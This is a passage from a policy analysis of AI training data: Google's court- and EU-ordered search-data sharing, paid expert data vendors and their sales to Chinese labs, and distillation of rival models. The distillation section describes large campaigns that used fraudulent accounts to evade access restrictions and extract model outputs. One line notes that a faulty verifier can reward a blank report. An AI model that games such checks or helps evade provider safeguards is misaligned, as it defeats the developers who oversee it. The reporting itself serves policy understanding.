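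Critics disagree about whether the order goes too far or not far enough. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warned that Mehta had narrowed the government's data proposals so much that they might not work. Google's index appears to be at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's. Tech Policy Press' *Search remedies in Google antitrust case can work* is more hopeful about sharing and syndication, but expresses doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic could seriously reduce Google's power without these measures. AEI worries that competitors will rely on Google's work instead of investing in their own.

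Hagiu and Wright also warn that forced sharing can hurt customers. In the worked example, if returns diminish slowly, pooling the two firms' data would raise firm A's quality from 50 to 52 and firm B's from 9 to 52. Customers would immediately have two good products, but each firm would have less reason to cut prices or improve its service to win users, because it would no longer have exclusive use of their data.

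Google has appealed, telling the court that sharing the data would expose its proprietary information and "jeopardize user privacy for hundreds of millions of Americans" (MediaPost, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*). In May 2026, Mehta refused to suspend the order because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it would do (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google may ask again, and the government has also appealed, to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others.

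*Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by late October the judge was complaining about how long the preparations were taking. In November, the technical committee told the judge that Google could syndicate results to AI companies for display while preventing their models from using the results for grounding. Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

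### The European duty to share

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for the largest online platforms. Article 6(11) requires Google to give other search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after anonymising any personal data. Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, but hardly anyone took it, so in July 2026 the European Commission specified what Google must provide. The table draws on the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Ted's post and Rijo (2026), *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*.

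| | Google's offer from 2024 | The Commission's 2026 measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries included | Exact queries that at least 30 signed-in users typed in 13 months | Queries in which at least 50 users searched for every word and name within a year, except the longest 5% |
| Location | Country | Region, where enough users share the same details |
| Age of data | 4.5 months on average | As recent as technically feasible, but at least seven days |
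| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years |
| Chatbots with search | Excluded | Included |
| Price | Based on the data's value, which the Commission rejected | Cost of sharing plus a limited return |

Google's rule for choosing queries removed between 90% and 100% of unique ones. It would probably remove a search for "replacement lid for blue teapot with bamboo handle", because few people type exactly those words. The Commission's rule would probably keep that query, because every word in it is common. The offer's poor uptake fits the view that rare queries are the valuable part, but the offer's other faults could also explain it.

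Recipients may use the data only to improve search. They may not train general-purpose AI models on it, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results. A chatbot company can use it to find better web pages on which to base its answers, so the duty may help OpenAI's search function catch up with Google's without giving OpenAI new training data for its models. The duty does not cover YouTube videos or other Google data unrelated to search.

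To qualify for Google's data, a search engine needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years of operation there or, if it is newer, more than €50 million in investment. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary, objects that these requirements shut out good newcomers with little money. Recipients also split the recurring common costs equally, which is harder on a small search engine than on OpenAI. But the price doesn't depend on how much the data is worth to the buyer, and Google can never add an extra margin when it sells to small and medium-sized companies.

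### Privacy and security

Search queries reveal illnesses, debts and affairs, and removing names doesn't always protect people. In 2006, AOL released supposedly anonymous search logs, and journalists identified individual users by reading each person's queries in sequence. In May 2026, Google's Sergei Vassilvitskii told Reuters that the company's security testers had re-identified users in less than two hours under the Commission's draft method, according to TNW's *Google’s top differential-privacy scientist*. Independent security researcher Lukasz Olejnik called the draft one of the biggest risks in Europe this year.

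The Commission strengthened the method before adopting it. Google must remove user identifiers and exact times, and can link at most three successive queries from one person. It can release a record with the user's location, device type and language only if at least 1,000 signed-in users share all three, up from 50 in the draft. The Commission says 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. It also dropped sponsored results and enlarged the regions after Google's tests found problems.

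Ted, whom the Commission paid to help design the method, says Google's two-hour claim applied to the draft, did not account for the contractual safeguards and was mostly unverified. Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment, delete it after 13 months, pass an independent audit before they receive any data and be audited again every year. Ted accepts that someone may still re-identify a few records, but argues that the technical steps only have to make this rare and uncertain enough for the other safeguards to handle.

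Wolters Kluwer finds the final version much better but doubts that it meets the EU's general standard for anonymity. The new dataset is useful because it can include unique queries made entirely of common words, but these queries also leave some risk. The measures deliberately protect the person who searches and not the person they search for, so a query containing a private individual's name can remain if enough people have searched for that name. EU privacy law still applies to how recipients handle such data.

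To reduce the risk from foreign governments, Google can reject applicants that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks. Google would be vetting its own competitors, and Wolters Kluwer argues that public authorities should make these judgments instead, because a private company lacks access to the necessary intelligence.

A price based on costs gives Google a strong reason to delay, because it earns almost nothing from sharing and helps its rivals by doing it. The measures provide no temporary access while the parties settle the price. On 29 September 2026, Google challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, and it has also asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime, according to CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order*. *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that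 the court refused the only such request so far under the Act, from TikTok's owner ByteDance. Google may have a stronger argument, because it couldn't take back data it had already shared if it later won. In similar cases the court ruled on suspension within about three months, which would put a decision around the end of December, just before sharing is due to start in January 2027.

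## Data made by paid experts and its sale across borders

A developer without millions of users can pay experts to make training data instead. It can also order examples of the exact skill its model lacks, which ordinary users may never demonstrate. American companies produce most of this data and sell it to developers in both the United States and China, and very few laws prevent this.

### How vendors make the data

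A developer usually orders data after testing its model and finding a task the model does badly. It then asks a vendor for data that teaches the task. Dagher describes developers coming back for more as each round of tests reveals another gap.

Vendors need people who already do the work well. Mercor, which started in 2023 as a recruiting business, has recruited about 50,000 scientists, lawyers, bankers and programmers, according to Forbes Hrvatska's *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*. Pay varies with skill. Surge AI's recruiting platform paid around $30 an hour, according to *Feeding the machine*, while Micro1, a younger competitor, pays $50 to $90 an hour to people who annotate videos of robots.

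These specialists write tasks, each with a worked answer or a rubric, which is a list of points on which a grader scores the model's attempt. A lawyer might ask the model to find the clause in a contract that conflicts with a client's instructions, and give points for finding it, citing it correctly and proposing a change that the other side could accept. Engineers then build the software in which the model will work, fill it with realistic files, and write verifiers, programs that check whether the model finished the task. For one recent set of simulated firms, Mercor hired 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience. Each spent five to ten days on it, for a total of roughly five to ten years of one person's work.

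The vendor also has to match each task's difficulty to the model. Reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts, so if a model always succeeds or always fails at a task, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing. Environments lose value over time partly because a task that was useful for training last year's model may be too easy for this year's.

Faulty environments can do harm. For example, a verifier that checks only whether a report exists will reward a blank one. Dagher notes that Epoch AI interviewed 18 people in the industry and found that the main obstacle to growth was quality control rather than finding experts.

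Some environments start from real company records. Micro1 buys or licenses emails, written procedures and Slack conversations, according to Business Today's *Meet Ali Ansari*. Companies that have closed are a useful source because they have no business left to protect. When Spirit Airlines went bankrupt, Google bid $10 million for some of its operating data and Micro1 made a late offer of $12.5 million. Báo Mới's *Chàng trai Mỹ gốc Iran sở hữu startup AI 4 tỷ USD* reported the bids before the court had chosen between them.

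Developers could do all this themselves, but they outsource it partly because copying hundreds of websites and office programs is slow, routine engineering, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries. A convincing copy of a workplace chat program costs around $300,000. Nathan Lambert, quoted by the blog bayesiansapien (2026), says the most expensive single environments cost more than $10 million. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, according to a September 2025 report that Barber and Denain cite in Epoch AI's newsletter.

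Vendors also decide whether to sell to one buyer or many. Suppose a vendor charges $300,000 for a shared environment and expects five buyers. A buyer who wants it exclusively has to pay for all five sales, or $1.5 million. Vendors reportedly charge four to five times as much for exclusive access, which is about what they would charge if they expected four or five customers for each product.

### The size of the vendors

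The table's figures come from *Feeding the machine*, Business Today, ChinaTalk, Forbes BiH and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American technology site The Information. Scale AI's valuation is based on the price Meta paid for its stake in the company.

| Vendor | Revenue | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surge AI | More than $1 billion in 2024 | At least $25 billion |
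| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | About $29 billion in June 2025 |
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | $10 billion in October 2025; seeking $20 billion |
| Micro1 | About $450 million over 12 months | $4.1 billion in September 2026 |
| AfterQuery | About $100 million a year | Not known |

The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies* reports that Mercor's revenue for those six months was 70% higher than for all of 2025. These figures include what Mercor pays its contractors, which is about two thirds of its revenue. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

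Mercor also depends on very few customers. Model developers supplied about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If two or three of them decided to build their own environments, the company would shrink quickly. Mercor forecasts that developers' share will fall below a third by 2030 as it sells to banks and other large firms, but it gave investors this forecast while raising money.

Accounts differ on how secure the leading vendors' market position is. Dagher argues that years of feedback have given a few firms know-how that keeps customers from leaving. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, argues that these startups have no lasting protection from competitors, and cites researchers who say Anthropic has tried many of them. Scale AI's experience fits Palazzolo's account better.

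### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then a leading data vendor, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta. Google, which had been Scale's largest customer, soon planned to leave, according to a Reuters report cited in Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, though it had started before the deal.

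Google would have worried even if Meta could not get its datasets, because a vendor's orders show which skills a customer's model lacks and what the customer plans to try next. A competitor that owns nearly half of the vendor might learn this. Buteau concludes that neutrality has become part of what a vendor sells.

Meta's purchase removed a neutral supplier from the market, but Meta's rivals weren't short of data for long. Micro1's annualised revenue grew from about $7 million in early 2025 to more than $100 million by December, and investors valued Mercor at $10 billion that October. Demand was already rising, so not all of this growth came from business that Scale lost. Still, Scale's biggest customer was able to leave and keep training competitive models, which is hard to reconcile with Dagher's claim that switching is too costly.

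Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a foreign competitor could invest in an American data vendor to get access to its datasets, or to learn the trade secrets of the developers it works for. The US government can review and block such investments through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, but it has no comparable procedure for a foreign company that buys the data.

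### The Mercor breach

On 30 March 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. The data allegedly included contractors' personal details, recorded interviews, source code and other company secrets. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for nonexclusive use, less than Mercor was then paying its contractors each day (more than $1.5 million).

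The $1 million price is poor evidence that expert-made data loses its value very fast. Kannegieter acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows how much training data the thieves got. Stolen data also sells at a discount because buyers cannot check it properly, risk prosecution, and know that competitors may buy the same files. Finally, $1 million was an asking price, and the data may never have sold.

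The loss of exclusivity is easier to estimate. A developer that paid $1.5 million for an exclusive environment with a shared price of $300,000 spent $1.2 million, or 80% of the total, to keep it from others. If the environment leaked, it would train the developer's model as well as before, but the developer would lose the exclusivity it paid for. Its lead would shrink as much as if the seller had licensed the environment to the same competitors.

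Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days and had not resumed them by July. Other customers evidently kept buying, since Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June. Customers pay a vendor mainly for new datasets, which a thief can't produce by copying existing ones.

Kannegieter worries that companies will stop investing in specialised data if others can steal it, and wants the government to help protect vendors, as the National Security Agency already helps defence contractors. Mercor has grown since the breach, which suggests that companies haven't stopped investing so far.

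Data can also leak through the people who make it, because a contractor with legitimate access sees how a developer wants its model to reason. Former Mercor employees told Forbes that from November 2024 they suspected some contractors of being North Korean operatives with stolen identities. Some reportedly worked on projects for American developers, including Anthropic, and one had become a trusted project leader. The suspected operatives were among the best programmers on the platform and worked up to 80 hours a week. Mercor later set up an anti-fraud team and hired an identity-checking company.

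### Sales to Chinese developers

Anna Tong reported in Forbes on 5 August 2026 that the American data vendors Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing had large Chinese customers, including the payments company Ant Group. The six largest Chinese AI laboratories reportedly spend about $500 million a year with American vendors.

That total is an informed guess. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two entrepreneurs in the data business gave it to Forbes, basing it on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It would be about 7% of Will Depue's estimate of worldwide spending on vendors, and about half of what Anthropic alone had discussed spending on environments in a year.

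The reported share of revenue from China varies widely between vendors. AfterQuery reportedly gets half of its revenue there, or at least $50 million a year. Mercor got about 2% of its revenue from Chinese customers in the second quarter of 2026, which would be $40 million a year at its June rate. Together they account for only about $90 million of the estimated $500 million. Either Surge, Turing and others sell about $410 million a year to Chinese developers, or the estimate is too high. Surge is certainly large enough to supply much of the difference, but no public figure shows whether it does.

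ChinaTalk found at least nine American vendors with Chinese customers, and saw data showing that Mercor had sold programming environments to Alibaba. The Information's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* reports that Appen, an older data company based in Australia, also serves Chinese developers. At a machine learning conference in Seoul, American sales teams met Chinese laboratories that had already listed what they wanted to buy. Tencent's list covered finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves.

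The sales led to a public quarrel in December. The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, which compete with Mercor, criticised it for selling to China, as Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and said that Chinese customers bring in less than 1% of revenue. This is lower than the figure for the second quarter, though both could be right if the share has fallen. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year to win more customers there, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

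Many of the Chinese orders are for off-the-shelf datasets, which a vendor sells to multiple customers. These appeal to buyers because earlier customers have already paid to find out which ones work. Chinese laboratories reportedly ask for the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought.

Buying tested data also saves computing power. ChinaTalk cites a study in which the model's attempts at tasks, called rollouts, took more than 70% of the time spent on reinforcement learning. At that rate, if a developer trains in ten equally demanding environments and three turn out to be faulty, it wastes 30% of its rollouts and so more than a fifth of its training time. Rollouts need a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips particularly lack. An American vendor that sells a tested environment to a Chinese developer therefore slightly weakens the effect of the chip controls.

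It is unclear how much the purchases have improved Chinese models. Dagher quotes SemiAnalysis's view that environments from Surge "played a huge part" in the abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but nobody has published a comparison of models trained with and without them. Lambert found that Chinese researchers often thought the data on sale in China was poor and spent much of their own time building environments, while companies the size of ByteDance and Alibaba can keep their own labelling teams.

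### What American law covers

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data, the Data Security Program, took effect in April 2025. It was written under a 2024 executive order by President Biden. The rule bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk to China and a few other countries, with criminal penalties for wilful violations. The threshold for "bulk" depends on the kind of data, ranging from the genomes of more than 100 people to the linked names and identifiers of more than 100,000.

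This rule doesn't cover ordinary expert-made data, because that data isn't about real people. A banker's model of an invented company and a cardiologist's diagnosis of an invented patient contain no personal data, and Dagher points out that section 202.249 of the rule excludes such material even if it is a trade secret. But the rule would apply to a medical dataset that a vendor built from the records of more than 10,000 real American patients, even if the vendor had removed their names. Company emails and chat logs could also bring a vendor under the rule if they identify enough people.

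Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict sales of American goods, software and technology, and sometimes services by American citizens and companies, as IANS's *US lawmakers seek China intelligence work ban* explains. The department's control list covers advanced chips but has no entry for training data. Americans may not help Chinese military intelligence, but the ban doesn't effectively reach civilian intelligence agencies. Congress authorised a wider ban in 2022 and the Biden administration proposed rules in 2024, but they were never finalised. A bipartisan group of lawmakers asked for them again in August 2026.

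Controls on particular buyers are broader. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, including software that may go freely to anyone else. Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, has been on it since January 2025. A training environment is largely software, so a vendor that sent one to Z.ai without a licence would be taking a legal risk. It is much less clear whether sending a set of written answers would carry the same risk. Dagher writes that virtually no laws govern vendors' dealings with Chinese AI companies, which is right for Alibaba or ByteDance but probably too strong for Z.ai.

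Tencent is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which has milder consequences. Being listed mainly affects business with the Pentagon and doesn't forbid American vendors to sell to the company. Just Security, a law and policy site, includes this list among the tools Washington could use against Chinese laboratories, along with the Entity List and a new sanctions order.

### The proposal to stop the sales

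Dagher wants the president to declare the supply of AI development services to China a national emergency and have the Justice Department extend the Data Security Program to those services. The new rule would ban sales to listed Chinese developers. Vendors would have to find out who owns any other customer and what it intends to train, and would be liable if they ignored obvious signs of a hidden Chinese buyer.

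Dagher argues that this data is scarce, expensive to produce, and made by American firms working with American professionals. Chinese developers would have to use scarce chips and skilled labour to make an equivalent, if they could make one at all. Enforcement looks manageable because vendors have only a handful of well-known customers. A whistleblower programme already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties, and each leading vendor employs tens of thousands of contractors who might notice a forbidden sale.

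The emergency powers behind the existing rule cannot be used to restrict "informational materials", a category Congress created to protect trade in things like books and films. Dagher avoids this limit by regulating data as a service made to a customer's specification, and by exempting anything available to the general public. But off-the-shelf datasets are not made to a customer's specification, so a rule that covered only custom work could miss many of the sales that Forbes reported. If the rule also covered finished datasets, vendors would have a stronger case against it in court.

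Critics also object that Chinese developers would find substitutes. They could buy from vendors outside the United States, make more data in-house, or train on American models' answers. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* reports that investors valued one Chinese vendor at $1 billion on $30 million in orders. Kannegieter lists older Chinese suppliers such as Datatang and Dataocean AI.

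But these substitutes are probably worse today. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited Chinese laboratories, argues that some of the laboratories copy American models because China has no equivalent of Surge or Mercor. A ban would therefore set Chinese developers back somewhat in the short run. It would also give them a reason to order from Chinese vendors, who would improve by filling orders, as American vendors did. The advantage to the United States depends on how long this improvement takes, and the funding rush suggests that it has already begun.

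Dagher responds to doubts about enforcement by arguing that smugglers also get chips into China, and nobody treats that as a reason to allow chip sales. The comparison is only partly fair, because one leaked dataset could serve every developer in China. But data loses value with age, so a ban that delayed each leak by six months would still deny Chinese developers much of the benefit.

A complete ban would cost vendors about $500 million a year, by the Forbes estimate. That is a minor objection for the industry as a whole, but the loss would be large for some firms. Mercor would be barely affected, while AfterQuery would lose half its business. A ban could therefore leave the market to the biggest vendors.

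A ban on sales to Chinese buyers could also help the biggest American developers. In the earlier example, the vendor wanted five times the shared price for exclusivity because it expected five buyers. If one of them was Chinese, a ban would cut that to four times, and a rich American developer could shut out smaller American ones more cheaply. This effect would be modest unless Chinese buyers were a large part of the market. Forbes BiH reports that some people in the industry fear restrictions would strengthen the largest American companies.

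Besides earning money from these sales, American vendors learn a lot about Chinese developers' plans, because an order shows what the buyer's model can't do. Google feared that Meta would learn about Google's plans in the same way. The US government benefits from this information only if vendors share it, and no rule requires them to.

A narrower restriction would avoid some of these drawbacks. Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, the pressure group whose report Townhall covers, proposes limiting sales of advanced, proprietary training products, particularly to buyers with ties to the Chinese military or the Communist Party, while exempting academic datasets and ordinary business information. It also wants federal contractors on sensitive AI work to disclose their Chinese customers. Another option is to restrict data by subject. ChinaTalk points out that programming environments also train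 models to find security holes, and that biology environments could help with gene synthesis and weapon design. A ban on the most dangerous subjects would be easier to justify, but dangerous programming data would be difficult to separate from harmless data, because the same exercise trains a model to repair a flaw and to exploit one.

### China's controls

China has reviewed data exports for longer than the United States has. Companies there need approval from the internet regulator to send abroad "important data", personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. Since 2024, they have been able to assume that their data doesn't count as important unless the authorities have notified them or published a description that covers it. An expert's solution to an accounting problem could therefore leave China as easily as it leaves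 the United States, unless officials classified it as important.

The Chinese state also influences what data Chinese developers buy. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it supports local annotation firms with cheap loans and office space, and sometimes requires AI companies to use data processed in mainland China. That requirement keeps American vendors out where it applies, even if the US government takes no action.

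In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that China's commerce ministry had spoken with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of key training data abroad and foreign downloads of their models. Officials were also discussing how to stop Western companies from acquiring leading Chinese startups. The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026) carried the story from Reuters, which could not verify it.

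The ministry's draft, published on 16 October, would add technologies to a catalogue of banned and restricted exports that China has long used to protect industries it leads. The previous revision, in July 2025, added battery manufacturing, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

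The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* that the draft revision of China's technology export catalogue would forbid the export of large models trained on the country's "core data", the most sensitive legal category, and require a licence for those trained on important data. The rule would apply even if the data never left the country, so a company that trained a model in Shanghai on restricted industrial records would need permission to send the model's parameters to a customer in Germany.

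A model would be exempt from the licence requirement for important data if that data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the model met other conditions, such as not reproducing the data in its answers. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 20 billion tokens, which could hold many sensitive records. The developer would also have to show that the data did not substantially improve the ability to develop core technology in its field. That condition may be harder to meet, because developers usually include specialised data to gain such an ability. Models trained on important data that anyone may lawfully obtain would also be exempt.

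The October draft is milder than the July report on open-weight models. According to the ministry's answers, reprinted by IT之家, developers could get an automatic licence to release restricted AI technology openly, approved more or less on filing. The ministry also said that most AI technology would remain free to export.

The draft was open for comment until 15 November, but companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, including transfers under way, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). They must register when they sell the technology abroad, license it to a foreign user, or come under foreign control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent in earlier revisions for requiring registration at this stage, and suggests that officials want to see what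 companies export before deciding what to license.

Foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, none of which would count as exporting it. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on records that no foreign company may see and sell access to it worldwide.

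## Training on the outputs of a rival's model

Anyone who can use a model can also save its answers and train another model on them. Developers call this distillation. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. A developer can use the teacher's answers in place of much of the material it would otherwise buy from experts.

### How a weaker model learns from a stronger one

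The student's developer sends the teacher questions or tasks and saves its outputs, which may be finished answers, the reasoning behind them, or a record of every step the teacher took while fixing a program. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts or write new tasks. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the student to imitate the answers, and reinforcement learning trains it on the tasks.

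Small amounts of a rival model's output can be useful for training. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents for a November 2026 report, which NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

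The student model learns more from reasoning than from final answers. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which is little help in solving the next one. A worked solution contains hundreds of steps, and the student learns to predict each step from the ones before it.

Copying a good solution also costs much less than finding one. Suppose a weak model solves a programming task once in 1,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each. Its developer would have to generate about 20 million tokens to get one solution. A teacher model that solves the task half the time would need about 40,000 tokens, which would cost $1 at $25 per million. An expert who took three hours at $60 an hour would cost $180.

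*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, explains that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which brings the larger gains. If training on this data raises the model's success rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten, it can begin to learn from its own attempts. Zyphra itself distils other models, and according to the post, hiring people to produce the same data is slow and far more expensive.

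Frontier developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. A developer distilling its own model can see all of the model's reasoning and the probability it gave to every possible token, while outsiders usually see only the text the product displays. The dispute is about companies that train on a competitor's outputs without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms have a similar restriction unless Anthropic has given permission.

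### What the American developers reported

OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs for distillation and had evaded its access restrictions. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes from this disclosure. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, says Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models, one involving 100,000 queries.

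Anthropic published the most detail. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. In a June letter, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*), or about 640,000 a day.

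Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account details and, in some cases, what other firms had seen on their own platforms. It also says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so the prompts are better evidence of intent than the switch. Anthropic describes hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on the same request, all aimed at one narrow skill.

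It is hard to tell from these counts how much training data the companies got. A model may need 50 calls to fix one program, and if each call counts as an exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cover about 260,000 such tasks. Some of the traffic may have been ordinary work, since US agencies later reported that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write and review its own software. DeepSeek, whose R1 model started the controversy in January 2025, accounts for less than 1% of the February total. But a low count doesn't prove that distillation had little effect, since the Shanghai project used only a few thousand answers.

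Anthropic also claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and cites this as a reason to keep restricting chip exports, a policy it has long supported. Its post gives good evidence that the companies collected answers, but does not measure how much their models improved as a result.

### The September 2026 advisory

The US government made its fullest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the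 core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also dismiss DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central, but scale is weak evidence of that. Even 10 billion tokens would be only 0.05% of a 20-trillion-token pretraining corpus, so distillation could be central to post-training but hardly to pretraining.

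Some details in the advisory are also wrong or puzzling. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, too late to help train the original versions of R1 and V3. The advisory's list of models that Moonshot distilled, 18 by the count in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and build on. The agencies may have better unpublished evidence, but readers can't check it.

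The US intelligence advisory says that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

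### Kimi K3 and the Chinese government's reply

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and came behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in Moonshot's own tests. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used them in Thailand, probably for training. He published no evidence for either claim.

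*White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities because the two models came out so close together. This is a good objection, since pretraining a model of that size takes months. But it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution, because developers can add new examples late in post-training. The agencies repeated in September that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data for K3.

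Nathan Lambert, who met some of the Kimi team in China, concludes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Lambert thinks Moonshot is solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic, in much the same way. If the allegation about chips is true, better chips would account for some of K3's quality, which also weakens the case for distillation as the main explanation.

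China's Commerce Ministry replied in late July. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* gives the full text in English. The ministry said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and that they were a double standard because many American companies, which it did not name, had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to have been copied, and that some already lead the world, for example in writing front-end web code. The timing argument is weak, since copying would also shorten the interval. Leading in a skill is better evidence of independent work, because a model trained only to imitate another seldom surpasses it.

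Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives one example that supports the ministry's claim about American companies. The American developer Thinking Machines trained partly on outputs from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had released that model openly and the use was lawful, whereas Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts.

At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. In documents that Reuters reviewed, the Chinese government encourages distillation, mainly to make AI cheap enough for factories, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

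### How much of the narrowing gap distillation explains

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The two figures cover different groups of models, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much China has caught up.

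Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The paper considers training on rivals' outputs as one of three ways to catch up. This narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little computing power more than it helps the leaders, and it is more useful for catching up than for overtaking.

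A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Sequoia, which invests in AI companies, argues that distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a strong base model into a nearly leading one, but doesn't fully explain China's lead in open models.

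How much distillation contributes also changes over time. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, Lambert argued that Claude had become a more valuable teacher model because it was unusually good at multi-step tasks. Lambert expected that advantage to shrink within months as other models learned the same skill.

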